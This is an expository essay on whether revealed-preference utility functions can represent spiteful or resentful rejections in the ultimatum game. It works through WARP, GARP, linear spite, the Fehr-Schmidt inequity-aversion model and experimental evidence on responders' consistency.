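# Can revealed-preference utility functions represent spiteful or resentful choices?

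## What are revealed preference, spite and resentment?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment with two players. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. For example, if the proposer offers 2 out of 10 dollars and the responder rejects the offer, he gives up 2 dollars and she loses the 8 she would have kept.

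He has given up 2 dollars to deprive her of 8. Economists typically describe choices with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person always takes the available outcome with the highest number. Revealed preference theory studies when such a function exists, given only a record of what someone chose and what else they could have had. The responder seems hard to fit into this theory, but how hard depends on what he would do in other circumstances. Spite and resentment can both produce this refusal, but they lead to different behaviour in those other circumstances.

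### Reading preference off choice

A menu is the set of options open to a chooser on one occasion. The responder's menu has two options: 2 for him and 8 for her, or nothing for either. A choice function is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option or options the chooser would take. This is an idealisation, because social scientists never observe choices from every possible menu, as Border (2012) remarks in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*.

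If someone takes x when y was on the menu, the observer infers that they like x at least as much as y. A utility function represents the choices (economists also say it rationalises them) if, on every menu, the chooser takes the option with the highest value. Only the order of the numbers matters. Giving 1 to "nothing for either" and 0 to the 2–8 split represents the responder's refusal, and so does giving them 500 and −3.

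The technical terms "utility" and "rational" do not imply satisfaction or praise. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who has to choose among 1, 2 and 1,001 dollars. This person takes 1,001 dollars when the only alternative is 1, but takes 2 dollars when all three are on offer. Most people would find these choices mad, but a utility function can still represent them: 3 for the 2 dollars, 2 for the 1,001 and 1 for the single dollar. Emotions are irrelevant to the definition, so a choice made in a rage can be just as rational, in this sense, as one made after careful calculation.

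*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a more extreme case, a chooser who has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, through some fault in his "operating system", systematically picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so a utility function represents them, but it ranks his options in the reverse order of how happy they would make him. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists who care about people's well-being cannot rely on choices alone. The responder's case requires only a narrower conclusion. A utility function that fits his choices ranks his options, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it also describes what he feels or why he acts.

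### What Samuelson hoped to avoid

The American economist Paul Samuelson deliberately left mental states out of revealed preference theory when he began the programme in 1938. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, places the programme at the end of economists' long move away from psychology. The economists of the 1870s had based their theory of demand on utility as felt pleasure and pain, which nobody can observe directly. In the 1930s their successors were replacing those quantities with rankings of better and worse, but the rankings were still in the consumer's mind. Samuelson wanted to start from purchases. Isaac, in notes for an economics class, quotes Samuelson's aim of freeing the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept."

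Utility nevertheless returned to the theory, and by 1947, according to Isaac, Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found a condition on purchases that holds exactly when some well-behaved preference ordering could have generated them, and much of the later work established equivalences of this kind. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow extended Samuelson's original condition from shopping budgets to any finite menu. Without that extension, the theory would be of little use for the ultimatum game, where the responder chooses between two outcomes rather than buying goods at prices.

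Utility returned as a summary of consistent choice. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this kind of description with one in physics, where a ball rolls down an inclined plane "as if to minimize the integral of action". The description helps physicists predict the ball's motion without having to suppose that the ball is trying to minimise anything.

### Two consistency conditions

Samuelson's condition is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. If someone chooses x when y is available, they do not choose y on another occasion when x is available, ties aside. Suppose a café offers tea, coffee and juice, and a customer takes tea. The next day the juice has run out and she takes coffee. She has violated WARP because tea and coffee were both available on both days, and no assignment of numbers can put each above the other.

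Condition alpha, which the economist Amartya Sen made standard, requires that an option someone chooses from a menu still be their choice when other options disappear. A traveller who picks Lisbon from Lisbon, Rome and Athens should still pick Lisbon after the flights to Athens sell out. The café customer fails this condition as well, because losing a drink she was not going to order changed her order. Rubinstein and Salant point out that, in practice, such failures make the result depend on how someone puts the question. If a waiter offers this customer all three drinks at once, she orders tea, but if he first asks whether she wants juice and, when she declines, whether she wants tea or coffee, she orders coffee.

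When the chooser always picks exactly one option and the record covers every menu, the two conditions are equivalent, and either one guarantees a preference ordering that fits the choices. They can differ when the chooser may find more than one option acceptable. Suppose a customer would take either tea or coffee when only those two are offered, but would take only tea when juice is offered too. Her choices satisfy alpha, since tea is still among them when juice is removed. But they violate the weak axiom in its usual general form, because coffee ranks equal to tea on the short menu and strictly below it on the longer one.

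Whether the weak axiom can detect an inconsistency also depends on which menus the record includes. Someone might take tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each time from a menu of two. These choices satisfy the weak axiom because no pair of drinks comes up twice, but no utility function fits them because they form a cycle. If the person also chose from a menu of all three drinks, any choice would contradict an earlier one. Border shows more generally that if the record includes every menu of two and of three options, and the person always chooses something, the weak axiom holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking fits the choices. For choices from budgets, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test for such cycles directly.

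Nothing in either condition mentions money or self-interest. A consistent saint passes, and so might a consistent sadist.

### What happens in the ultimatum game

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first published ultimatum experiment, which examined how students behaved in the simplest form of the bargaining problem.

That form has a single offer and a single reply. If both players care only about their own money, the standard prediction is that the responder will accept any positive amount, even a cent, because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount she can.

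*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) explains that there are other equilibria. If a responder is set on refusing anything under 4 dollars and the proposer believes it, she offers 4, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. But a responder who wants only money has no reason to carry out the threat, because once he is offered 1 dollar, refusing it costs him that dollar.

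People do not play this way. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the 1982 figures. The stakes went up to 10 Deutschmarks. Proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and an equal split was the most common offer, made in 7 of 21 games. When experienced players met the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers. The samples are small, but the pattern has held up. Across the three decades of experiments that Güth and Kocher survey, offers average around 40 to 50% and responders almost always accept them. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. An offer of 2 out of 10 is right at that threshold, so rejecting it is not unusual.

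Refusals are better evidence about motives than offers. Given how often responders reject low offers, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering between 40% and half, so a generous-looking offer may only be prudent. But a responder who wants only money has no reason to turn it down in a game played once. van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, describe a starker result from a bargaining game with alternating offers that Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth ran in 1989. Players commonly rejected a very unequal proposal and then made a counterproposal that gave themselves less than they had just turned down.

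### How spite and resentment come apart

Spite, as used here, means giving negative weight to another person's gain, whatever that person has done. Resentment is a wish to refuse or punish that arises from how another person has treated the chooser. These definitions are stricter than everyday usage, in which people would call the refusal of 2 dollars spiteful whatever the motive.

Spite does not require a prior slight. For example, a spiteful man might pay 2 dollars to destroy 8 dollars that a stranger has just received, even though the stranger has done nothing to him and does not know he exists. The same man would reject an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 in an ultimatum game, because rejecting it also costs him 2 dollars and the other player 8. He would reject it even if a machine had chosen the split at random.

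A different person leaves the button alone because she has no quarrel with the stranger. If a machine draws a split of 2 for her and 8 for someone else, she takes her 2. She refuses the 2 only out of resentment, when a proposer who could have offered half offers it and adds that it is more than she deserves.

A spiteful responder and a resentful one both reject an insulting offer in the ultimatum game, so an observer who sees only that game cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, the observer has to change how the offer came about while keeping the amounts of money the same.

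Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept a 9–1 split against themselves when it results from chance, or when the rules force the proposer to be unfair. Spite alone cannot explain the difference, because the payoffs are identical. They also describe Joseph Henrich's study of the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where the average offer was 26%, the most common was 15%, and responders accepted almost any offer. In questionnaires and interviews, participants attributed both their role in the game and the amount they received to luck. This fits an explanation based on resentment, since people who blame luck for a low offer have no one to resent. However, a comparison between societies that differ in many other ways is weaker evidence than a change of rules within one experiment.

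This does not mean that every refusal is resentful. The result on chance offers is about how often people accept, so some responders may still act from spite. Others may dislike unequal payoffs, whether they are behind or ahead. Economists call this inequity aversion, and like spite, it depends only on the amounts.

### What one refusal refutes

The responder who turned down 2 dollars cares about something besides his own money, unless he rejected the offer by mistake. Güth and Kocher argue that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot explain the general pattern of such rejections. A utility function can still represent his choice if it ranks "nothing for either" above "2 for him and 8 for her". His single choice cannot violate the weak axiom, because a violation requires two conflicting choices.

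People often miss this, and van Damme and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their axioms for individual choice let a person's utility depend on the whole outcome, including the other player's share. When they turned to games, they assumed for simplicity that everyone wanted money. Many later readers mistook this simplification for part of the theory.

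This is a weak defence of utility maximisation, though, because some utility function would have fitted an acceptance just as well. Nothing the responder did with that one offer could have counted against the theory. Testing it requires a pattern of choices, such as what he does with 4 dollars instead of 2, with a split that a machine drew, or with the money of a stranger who has done him no harm. The man with the button seems easier to represent, since he treats the same amounts the same way wherever they come from. The woman is harder, because she ranks 2 for herself and 8 for someone else above nothing for either of them on one occasion and below it on another. An analyst could always adjust the outcomes or their values after seeing what she does, but a utility function made to fit in that way rules nothing out. The open question is whether one utility function, fixed in advance, fits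 the whole pattern of refusals.

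## Can a fixed dislike of another person's gain be a utility function?

It can, and the formula is short. Let x be the chooser's own payoff and y the other person's. A spiteful person's utility is

u = x − s·y

where s, a number above zero, is the degree of spite. If s is 0.1, he minds the other person gaining a dollar as much as he minds losing 10 cents. Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, define spite in the same way.

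If the responder accepts an offer of 2 dollars out of 10, his utility is 2 − 8s. If he rejects it, his utility is 0. He therefore rejects the offer when 2 − 8s is negative, or when s is greater than 0.25. This threshold is the 2 dollars he loses by refusing divided by the 8 dollars the proposer loses.

More generally, he rejects any offer below 10s/(1 + s) dollars out of 10. His minimum is 2 dollars when s is 0.25 and about 3.33 dollars when s is 0.5. If s is above 1, he rejects even an equal split, because her 5 dollars bother him more than his own 5 dollars please him.

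These choices satisfy the weak axiom and condition alpha because the formula gives each pair of payoffs a number that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Removing an option he was not going to take therefore cannot change his choice.

The sign in front of s is essential. The textbook chapter *Distribution* points out that altruism, a positive weight on the other person's payoff, could explain why proposers make generous offers but not why responders reject offers. Rejection leaves both players with less, so an altruist has even more reason to accept than a selfish person.

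### Disliking inequality instead

A responder might also reject 2 dollars because he dislikes having less than the proposer. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for this kind of person. For two people it is

u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the other person is ahead, or zero if they are not. The parameter α is the utility the chooser loses for each dollar he is behind, and β is the utility he loses for each dollar he is ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies to any outcome.

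Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. If β is 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. If β is 1, he would throw a dollar away just to reduce his lead, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make a person who is ahead of him lose $1.25, and they think that some people in bargaining experiments behave this way.

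If a responder accepts 2 dollars out of 10, he is 6 dollars behind and his utility is 2 − 6α. He rejects the offer when α is greater than 1/3. If α is 0.5, he rejects anything below 2.50 dollars. But no value of α makes him refuse an equal split, since accepting it does not put him behind.

### Why a refusal cannot separate them

If we know only that someone refused 2 dollars, he could have an s above 0.25 or an α above 1/3. These thresholds are equivalent because, when the chooser has less than the other person, the Fehr-Schmidt function simplifies to (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing this by 1 + α does not change how it ranks outcomes and gives x − s·y, with s equal to α/(1 + α), so an α of 1/3 becomes an s of 1/4.

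So when every option leaves an inequity-averse person behind or level with the other person, he chooses exactly as some spiteful person would. Offering him 1, 3 or 4 dollars as well would not help show which he is. Even paying to destroy a stranger's windfall fits both descriptions if the stranger was at least as well off as the payer to begin with.

The way to separate them is to put the chooser ahead. Suppose he can have 6 dollars for himself and 4 for the other person, or 6 for himself and 2 for the other person. A spiteful chooser compares 6 − 4s with 6 − 2s and leaves the other person with 2. An inequity-averse chooser compares 6 − 2β with 6 − 4β and leaves the other person with 4, as long as β is above zero. His own payoff is 6 either way, so even a weak preference should show up. (If β is exactly zero he does not care, and his choice is uninformative.)

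Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people have a negative β, meaning that they enjoy being ahead. They leave these people out because such people would have virtually no effect on equilibrium in the paper's games. That is reasonable for their purposes, but here it excludes the people we want to identify. If β is negative and equal in size to α, the function reduces to linear spite.

### Fair and unfair people both reject

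To try to learn what kind of person rejects low offers, experimenters have observed the same people in other games, most often the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Since the other player can't reject the division, fear of rejection can't explain a generous one.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had people play both games with 20 euros. They surveyed a representative sample of 754 adults from one city in their homes and repeated the study with 623 students in a laboratory. As responders, participants stated in advance which offers they would accept. About 45% of the adults and 19% of the students rejected every offer below an equal split.

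Of the adults who did this, 70% had given away half the money as dictators and 17% had given nothing. Among the students, the figures were 72% and 15%. People who had given half or nothing were more likely to insist on an equal split than people who had given an amount in between.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues regard giving nothing and rejecting unequal offers as an unequivocal sign of competitive spite, since a purely selfish person would give nothing but accept any positive offer. I think no single choice in these two games supports such a strong interpretation.

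Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a dictator gives nothing whenever β is below 0.5, because giving away a dollar costs him a dollar and reduces his lead by only two dollars. Someone with an α of 3 and a β of 0.3 would keep all 20 euros as a dictator and refuse every unequal offer as a responder. But he would leave the other person with 4 dollars rather than 2 when it cost him nothing. The 17% and 15% may include people like him.

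Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, sorted rejecters differently. In their study, 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs played an ultimatum game over 1,500 yen and also watched dictators divide the same sum with someone else. As observers, they could spend their own money to reduce an unfair dictator's earnings by four times the amount they spent.

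In the ultimatum game, 263 people rejected at least one offer of a third or less. Of these, 144 also paid to punish unfair dictators and 119 did not. Yamagishi and colleagues call the first group altruistic punishers and the second spiteful punishers. The altruistic punishers scored 0.35 and the spiteful punishers −0.33 on a standardised measure of prosocial behaviour in seven other games, where the average is zero. Together, the two groups scored about the same as everyone else. A mixture like this could explain why, as Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) note, earlier studies found no strong correlation between the lowest offer people accept and how prosocial they are in other games.

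However, many of the 119 may not be spiteful in the sense of the formula. Refusing 500 yen out of 1,500 means giving up 500 to take away 1,000, which requires an s above 0.5. Spending one yen to take four from a dictator requires only an s above 0.25, so a person with a fixed s who refused the 500 yen should have been eager to spend money against the dictator too. Inequity aversion could still fit if the observers had more money than the dictators they were watching. The motive sounds more like resentment if, as Yamagishi and colleagues suggest, these people reject offers because the proposer is trying to impose a lower status on them, whereas the dictator has done nothing to them.

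Espín and colleagues found a pattern that fits spite better. They measured how willing 713 residents of Granada were to wait for larger payments, and had them play both roles in an ultimatum game. Compared with the most patient people, the most impatient demanded about 6% more of the sum as responders but offered about 4% less as proposers. If they rejected low offers to uphold a norm of fairness, they should not have made lower offers themselves. Poor strategic thinking might also explain this, but it should have reduced the impatient people's own expected earnings. Those were not significantly lower, while their partners' were. The effects are small, and because they are averages, they cannot show that any particular rejecter was spiteful.

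### Is some spite necessary?

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, argue that at least one kind of morality cannot by itself lead someone to refuse money, even if fair-minded people also reject low offers. They add a moral term to the Fehr-Schmidt function. This term is the payoff a person would get if the other player followed the same strategy as he does, and it is loosely based on Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. The imagined payoff has weight κ, between 0 and 1, and the person's actual payoff has weight 1 − κ.

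The moral term makes sense only if both players can follow the same strategy, so in the model each player chooses an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before learning their role. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use "spite" to mean a positive α, an aversion to being behind. This is broader than a general dislike of other people's gains, and it includes Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse people.

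They prove that, as long as κ is below 1, a person rejects some positive offers if and only if α is positive. When α is zero, he accepts every positive offer because he has neither a selfish nor a moral reason to refuse. Accepting increases his actual payoff, and the moral term counts against refusing an offer as low as his own, because two people following that strategy would both end up with nothing.

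Now suppose α is slightly above zero. As the offer shrinks towards zero, the benefit of accepting it shrinks too, but the gap between the two players grows towards the whole sum. At some point the penalty for being behind exceeds the benefit, and he rejects the offer.

Morality still affects how much he rejects. Suppose he values money linearly and his own offer is at least as high as the lowest offer he would accept. He then rejects 2 dollars out of 10 when 2(1 − κ) is less than 6α. This requires α to exceed 1/3 when κ is zero, as before, but only 1/4 when κ is 0.25. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe morality as an amplifier of social preferences. In the formula, a higher κ amplifies them by reducing the weight on the money he would receive while leaving the penalty for being behind unchanged.

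The result depends heavily on which motives the function includes. The only one that can make a responder want to refuse money is a dislike of being behind. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe leave out reciprocity, so they would have to attribute a refusal made purely out of resentment to α or to noise. They also acknowledge that there is more to morality than imagining everyone following one's own strategy. Someone with a rule against taking part in unfair deals might refuse 2 dollars without minding the proposer's 8. The proof shows that selfishness and this one form of moral reasoning are not enough to produce a refusal, not that everyone who refuses is spiteful.

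They also estimated the function from an earlier experiment at Tilburg University, using the choices of 96 participants in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and simplified ultimatum games. The version with three types of people gives these results:

| Share of participants | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) | κ (morality) | Predicted gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | nearly 40% |
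| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | nothing |

The 38% have preferences close to linear spite with a moral term added, since their α and β are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. The 29% dislike inequality in both directions. The model predicts that both groups reject some positive offers and that the remaining 33% accept every offer. This pattern resembles the mixture Brañas-Garza and colleagues found.

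The numbers are much less convincing than the pattern. The α of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.08, so it may well be zero, and the model would then predict that the fair-minded group never rejects an offer. Separate estimates for each participant imply an average minimum acceptable offer of about 3% of the sum, whereas Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed 33%. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe attribute part of this gap to the Tilburg experiment, where 81% of participants accepted even an 85–15 split, and they treat the exercise as qualitative.

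### Is this already a trick?

One might object that including the other person's payoff in the function already makes the theory fit the choices. In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) discusses the more general objection that economists can explain anything by choosing the right preferences. Fehr and Schmidt replied that experiments now allow economists to examine preferences rigorously.

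A more direct reply is that the proposer's 8 dollars were part of the option before the responder chose, so the analyst did not have to invent a new outcome to explain the refusal. If the analyst assumes linear spite, a responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 must also refuse 1 dollar out of 10 and 4 out of 20. He must be willing to pay 2 dollars to destroy any stranger's 8, and he must leave the other person with 2 dollars rather than 4 when his own payoff is 6 either way. If he chooses differently in any of these cases, he does not have a fixed s.

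Both functions also imply that he will accept the 2 dollars if refusing would not hurt the proposer. This is the case in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps her share even if the responder turns down his. Refusing then costs him 2 dollars, takes nothing from her and leaves him further behind. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compared this game experimentally with the ordinary ultimatum game and found that impunity minimised rejections. This supports both functions but doesn't help to choose between them.

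An analyst can still choose parameters to get the prediction they want. The survey *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports that the Fehr-Schmidt function fits data well in several kinds of game, but Shaked objects to how Fehr and Schmidt chose their numbers. From ultimatum games, they inferred that 40% of people had a β of at least 0.5, and they set β at 0.6 for this group. They then used their estimates to predict what happens when five responders compete for one proposer's offer. By Shaked's calculation, their numbers imply an 83% chance that the proposer gets nearly everything, close to the 80% that experimenters observed. A β of 0.84 would have fit the ultimatum data equally well, but the prediction would have been about 50%.

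Shaked is right that this weakens the evidence for the function. But it also means that the function could have been wrong, unlike one that fits every choice. The remedy is to set the parameters using one group of choices and test them on another. For example, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 10% of people had an α of 4 and that nobody else's was above 1. A responder needs an α above 2 to refuse 8 euros out of 20, so about 10% of people should insist on an equal split. In the experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 45% of the adults and 19% of the students insisted on one. The assumed distribution is therefore wrong, at least for these populations, and more people would need a larger α.

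Both functions depend only on the two payoffs, so no choice of s, α or β lets either one represent a responder who refuses 2 dollars from a person but accepts the same split from a machine.

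## Do people who punish unfair offers choose consistently?

A person's choices might fit neither linear spite nor the Fehr-Schmidt function but still fit some other utility function of the two payoffs. Economists can test all such functions at once by checking whether the person's choices contradict each other. They first applied this test to people who give money away and later to people who refuse it.

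### Contradictions between budgets

Suppose a man has an income of 10 to spend on dollars for himself and dollars for someone else. At prices (1, 2), a dollar for himself costs 1 and a dollar for the other person costs 2. He picks (2, 4), which is 2 dollars for himself and 4 for the other person, and costs 2 + 8 = 10. At prices (2, 1), he picks (4, 2), which costs 8 + 2 = 10.

At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost 8. He could have used the remaining 2 to get (4, 3), but he chose (2, 4). If he prefers more money to less, he must rank (2, 4) above (4, 2). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning he must rank (4, 2) above (2, 4), and no utility function can represent both rankings.

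GARP extends this reasoning to chains. Suppose someone chose A when he could afford B, B when he could afford C, and C when he could afford D. He violates GARP if he chooses D when A would have cost less than he spent. If A would have cost exactly what he spent, he passes, because he may be indifferent. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) explains that with only two goods, comparing choices in pairs is enough to detect any violation.

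In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP exactly when some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises it. Locally non-satiated means close to every outcome there is another the person prefers. If such a function exists, so does one that is continuous, concave and increasing in both goods.

To find the function, one looks for a utility level U and a positive number λ for each choice, where λ is the value of one more unit of income. For any two choices s and t, these numbers have to satisfy

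Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ·(cost of s at t's prices − income at t)

In the example, this means U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Each level would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist. If the man had picked (4, 3) and (3, 4) instead, each would have cost 11 at the other's prices. Setting both levels to 0 and both λs to 1 would then work and would give the function min(x + 2y, 2x + y). On each budget, nothing he could afford has a higher value than what he picked.

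### Measuring a violation

One careless choice can violate GARP, so economists also use the CCEI to measure how serious a violation is. They calculate it by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The man had 10 to spend, and the option he passed over cost 8. If his budget shrank to 8, that option would cost all he had, and the contradiction would become a possible tie. His CCEI is 8/10, or 0.8. A score of 1 means there is no violation, or only one that an arbitrarily small cut in the budgets would remove.

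The missing 0.2 measures waste. The man spent 10 when, judging by his other choice, he could have had something at least as good for 8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) shows that GARP is also the exact condition for someone to get each level of utility at the lowest possible cost.

### When the other person's gain is a bad

A spiteful person passes this test because he keeps everything on each of these budgets, just as a selfish person would, so his choices never conflict. By Afriat's theorem, his choices fit a utility function that increases in both payoffs. But any such function ranks a split of 2 for him and 8 for the proposer above nothing for both, so it cannot explain why he refuses that offer.

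One remedy is to treat the other person's loss as the second good. The value of x − s·y rises with every dollar the other person loses, so GARP applies again if the other person has enough to lose. As in the example, a man who destroys 4 dollars when destruction is expensive and 2 when it is cheap has a CCEI of 0.8.

In *Revealed social preferences*, Dolgopolov and Freer (2018) derive a test of this sort for a "carrot-stick" game, but they do not apply it to data. The first player sends money, and the second can then pay to raise or lower the first player's payoff. A player whose utility falls with the other's payoff never pays to raise it, and an altruist never pays to lower it. Inequality aversion is the only theory they consider that allows one person to do both.

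Another remedy is an upward-sloping budget, on which both payoffs rise together and the chooser decides where to stop. Anyone who stops below the top gives up some of their own money to reduce the other person's.

Both remedies still need some restriction on the utility function. Without one, a constant function, which gives every outcome the value 0, rationalises any data, since no option on a menu has a higher value than the one the person chose. Local non-satiation excludes constant functions because it requires every outcome to have a better one close to it.

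Even if we assume non-satiation, ordinary ultimatum games can't test whether responders choose consistently. Castillo, Cross and Freer point out in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings* that a responder facing a series of different offers can never violate GARP. Each menu contains only one offer and the option of nothing for either player, so he never has to choose between two offers. Suppose he accepts 1 dollar, rejects 2 and accepts 3. An analyst can explain these choices by assigning a utility of 1 to both offers he accepts, 0 to nothing for either player and −1 to the offer he rejects. To test consistency, experimenters have to assume more about responders' preferences or give them more options.

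### Consistent givers and jealous choosers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran the first of these tests with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner. Most students did this on eight budgets, and the 34 in the last session did it on 11. In one task, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if given to the partner. Points were worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one task chosen at random.

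Of the 176 students, 158 (90%) had no violations. Another 14 had violations so slight that their CCEI was still 1, and only three scored below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller adopted. The lowest score was 0.83.

To check that the test was hard to pass by chance, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. About 22% of them had no violations on eight budgets, compared with 91% of the real students. On 11 budgets, the figures were about 5% and 85%.

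Forty students kept everything on every budget. Any linearly spiteful students would be among these forty, but these budgets cannot distinguish spiteful students from selfish ones. Andreoni and Miller therefore also gave the students in the last session five upward-sloping budgets. The experimenters fixed how many tokens each person got, and the student chose a value for every token, from 0 to 10 cents. When the student had 10 tokens and the partner had 130, choosing 10 cents gave the student $1 and the partner $13, while choosing 6 cents gave them $0.60 and $7.80.

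Students chose the full 10 cents in 88% of these decisions. Eight of the 34 students chose less at least once, mostly when the partner was far ahead. The paper's introduction describes all eight as having convex preferences. This means that if they like two outcomes at least as much as a third, they also like any average of the two at least as much as the third. The detailed analysis supports this description for only four students. The other four made choices that contradicted their earlier choices on the ordinary budgets.

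Few of these choices look like linear spite. When a chooser can only scale both payoffs up or down together, x − s·y changes linearly, so a linearly spiteful person or someone with a Fehr-Schmidt function should choose either 10 cents or 0. Only one student ever chose 0. The rest of the eight were willing to give up some of their own money, but not all of it, to reduce the partner's lead, which requires a curved function.

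### Letting responders shrink the sum

*What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2003) reports an experiment with a convex ultimatum game, in which the proposer offers a percentage split and the responder chooses how far to shrink the sum. If the proposer offers 20% of 10 dollars, the responder can take 2 dollars and leave the proposer 8, shrink the sum to 5 dollars so that the responder gets 1 and the proposer gets 4, or shrink it to nothing. About half of the participants cared only about money.

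They played only once, so the experimenters could learn little about whether any one person's choices fit a utility function, as Andreoni and colleagues later noted. For *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2005), Andreoni's team recruited 96 students at the University of Wisconsin. Half played the convex game and half the ordinary one, with 24 responders in each. Each student played 20 rounds with changing anonymous partners, with 10 quarters at stake in each round. The responder chose how many quarters to divide, which could be any number in the convex game but only 0 or 10 in the ordinary one.

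Andreoni and colleagues examined whether the responders' choices could fit convex preferences, which need not increase in the other person's payoff. Such preferences could fit almost any set of responses, so the researchers added a condition they call regularity. Under this condition, each responder has a most preferred offer and shrinks offers closer to it no more than offers further away. For example, a responder who accepted 10% and 50% in full but rejected 30% would violate regularity.

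In the convex game, eight of the 24 responders satisfied these conditions exactly in all 20 rounds. Three of these eight accepted every offer, but they never received a very low one. Thirteen other responders came close to satisfying the conditions. Andreoni and colleagues classified the remaining three as not regular because making any one of them regular would have required total changes of more than $12 to the sums being divided, which added up to $50 over the whole game.

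They conclude that about 90% of responders have well-behaved preferences. This is less impressive than 90% passing GARP would be, because there was no natural cut-off between close and not close, and they drew the line where three people seemed to stand out. They also have no benchmark for how often random responders would count as close.

Their evidence from prediction is better. They fitted utility functions to the choices in the convex game and used them to predict how often a separate group of 24 responders would accept each offer in the ordinary game. The predictions from a flexible quadratic function and from the Fehr-Schmidt function were both statistically indistinguishable from the actual acceptance rates. This avoids the problem Shaked complained of. With so few responders, however, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

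The Fehr-Schmidt function did worse with individuals. It implies that people accept or reject offers in full, but 129 of the 480 responses in the convex game were partial. For the 15 responders whose utility functions had to be estimated, choices would have needed to change by an average of $9.90 to fit the Fehr-Schmidt function and $6.10 to fit the quadratic. Some of the quadratic's advantage comes from having more parameters.

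### Refusals across nine games

Castillo and colleagues kept the usual choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, but varied how much money the proposer had and how much she had to give up for each dollar the responder received. In one game, she had 24 dollars, and the responder received 3 dollars for each dollar she gave up. In another, she had 60 dollars and had to give up 5 for each dollar he received. They asked 83 students at Georgetown University to state in advance whether they would accept each of 13 offers in nine such games, so each student made 117 decisions as a responder.

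Since a responder's choices cannot violate GARP, Castillo and colleagues also assumed quasi-monotonicity, which means that a person likes any change in which neither payoff falls and his own rises by at least as much as the other person's. If a responder accepts 2 dollars when the proposer gets 8, he must also accept 3 when she gets 9, but he can reject 3 when she gets 12. He must accept any offer that gives him at least as much as her. The Fehr-Schmidt function meets this condition, as does linear spite with s up to 1.

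Of the 83 students, 54 (65%) never violated the consistency condition, and 75 (90%) had at most five violations. But these figures include 31 students who accepted every offer, which satisfies the condition automatically. Of the 52 who rejected at least one offer, 23 (44%) had no violations and 44 (85%) had at most five.

Almost no artificial responders had zero violations, whichever way Castillo and colleagues constructed them. Those that decided each offer by a coin toss averaged 47 violations, compared with 2.4 for the students. But the limit of five violations is less demanding than it sounds. Artificial responders that accepted each offer at the same rate as the students averaged 7.1 violations, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so a fair number of them must also have had five or fewer.

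The same students also played as proposers, choosing offers from budgets to which GARP does apply. Sixty-nine of the 83 satisfied it exactly, compared with about 10% of random choosers. But a proposer's choice depends both on which offers she expects the responder to accept and on how much she likes the outcomes, so this result is evidence about preferences and beliefs together.

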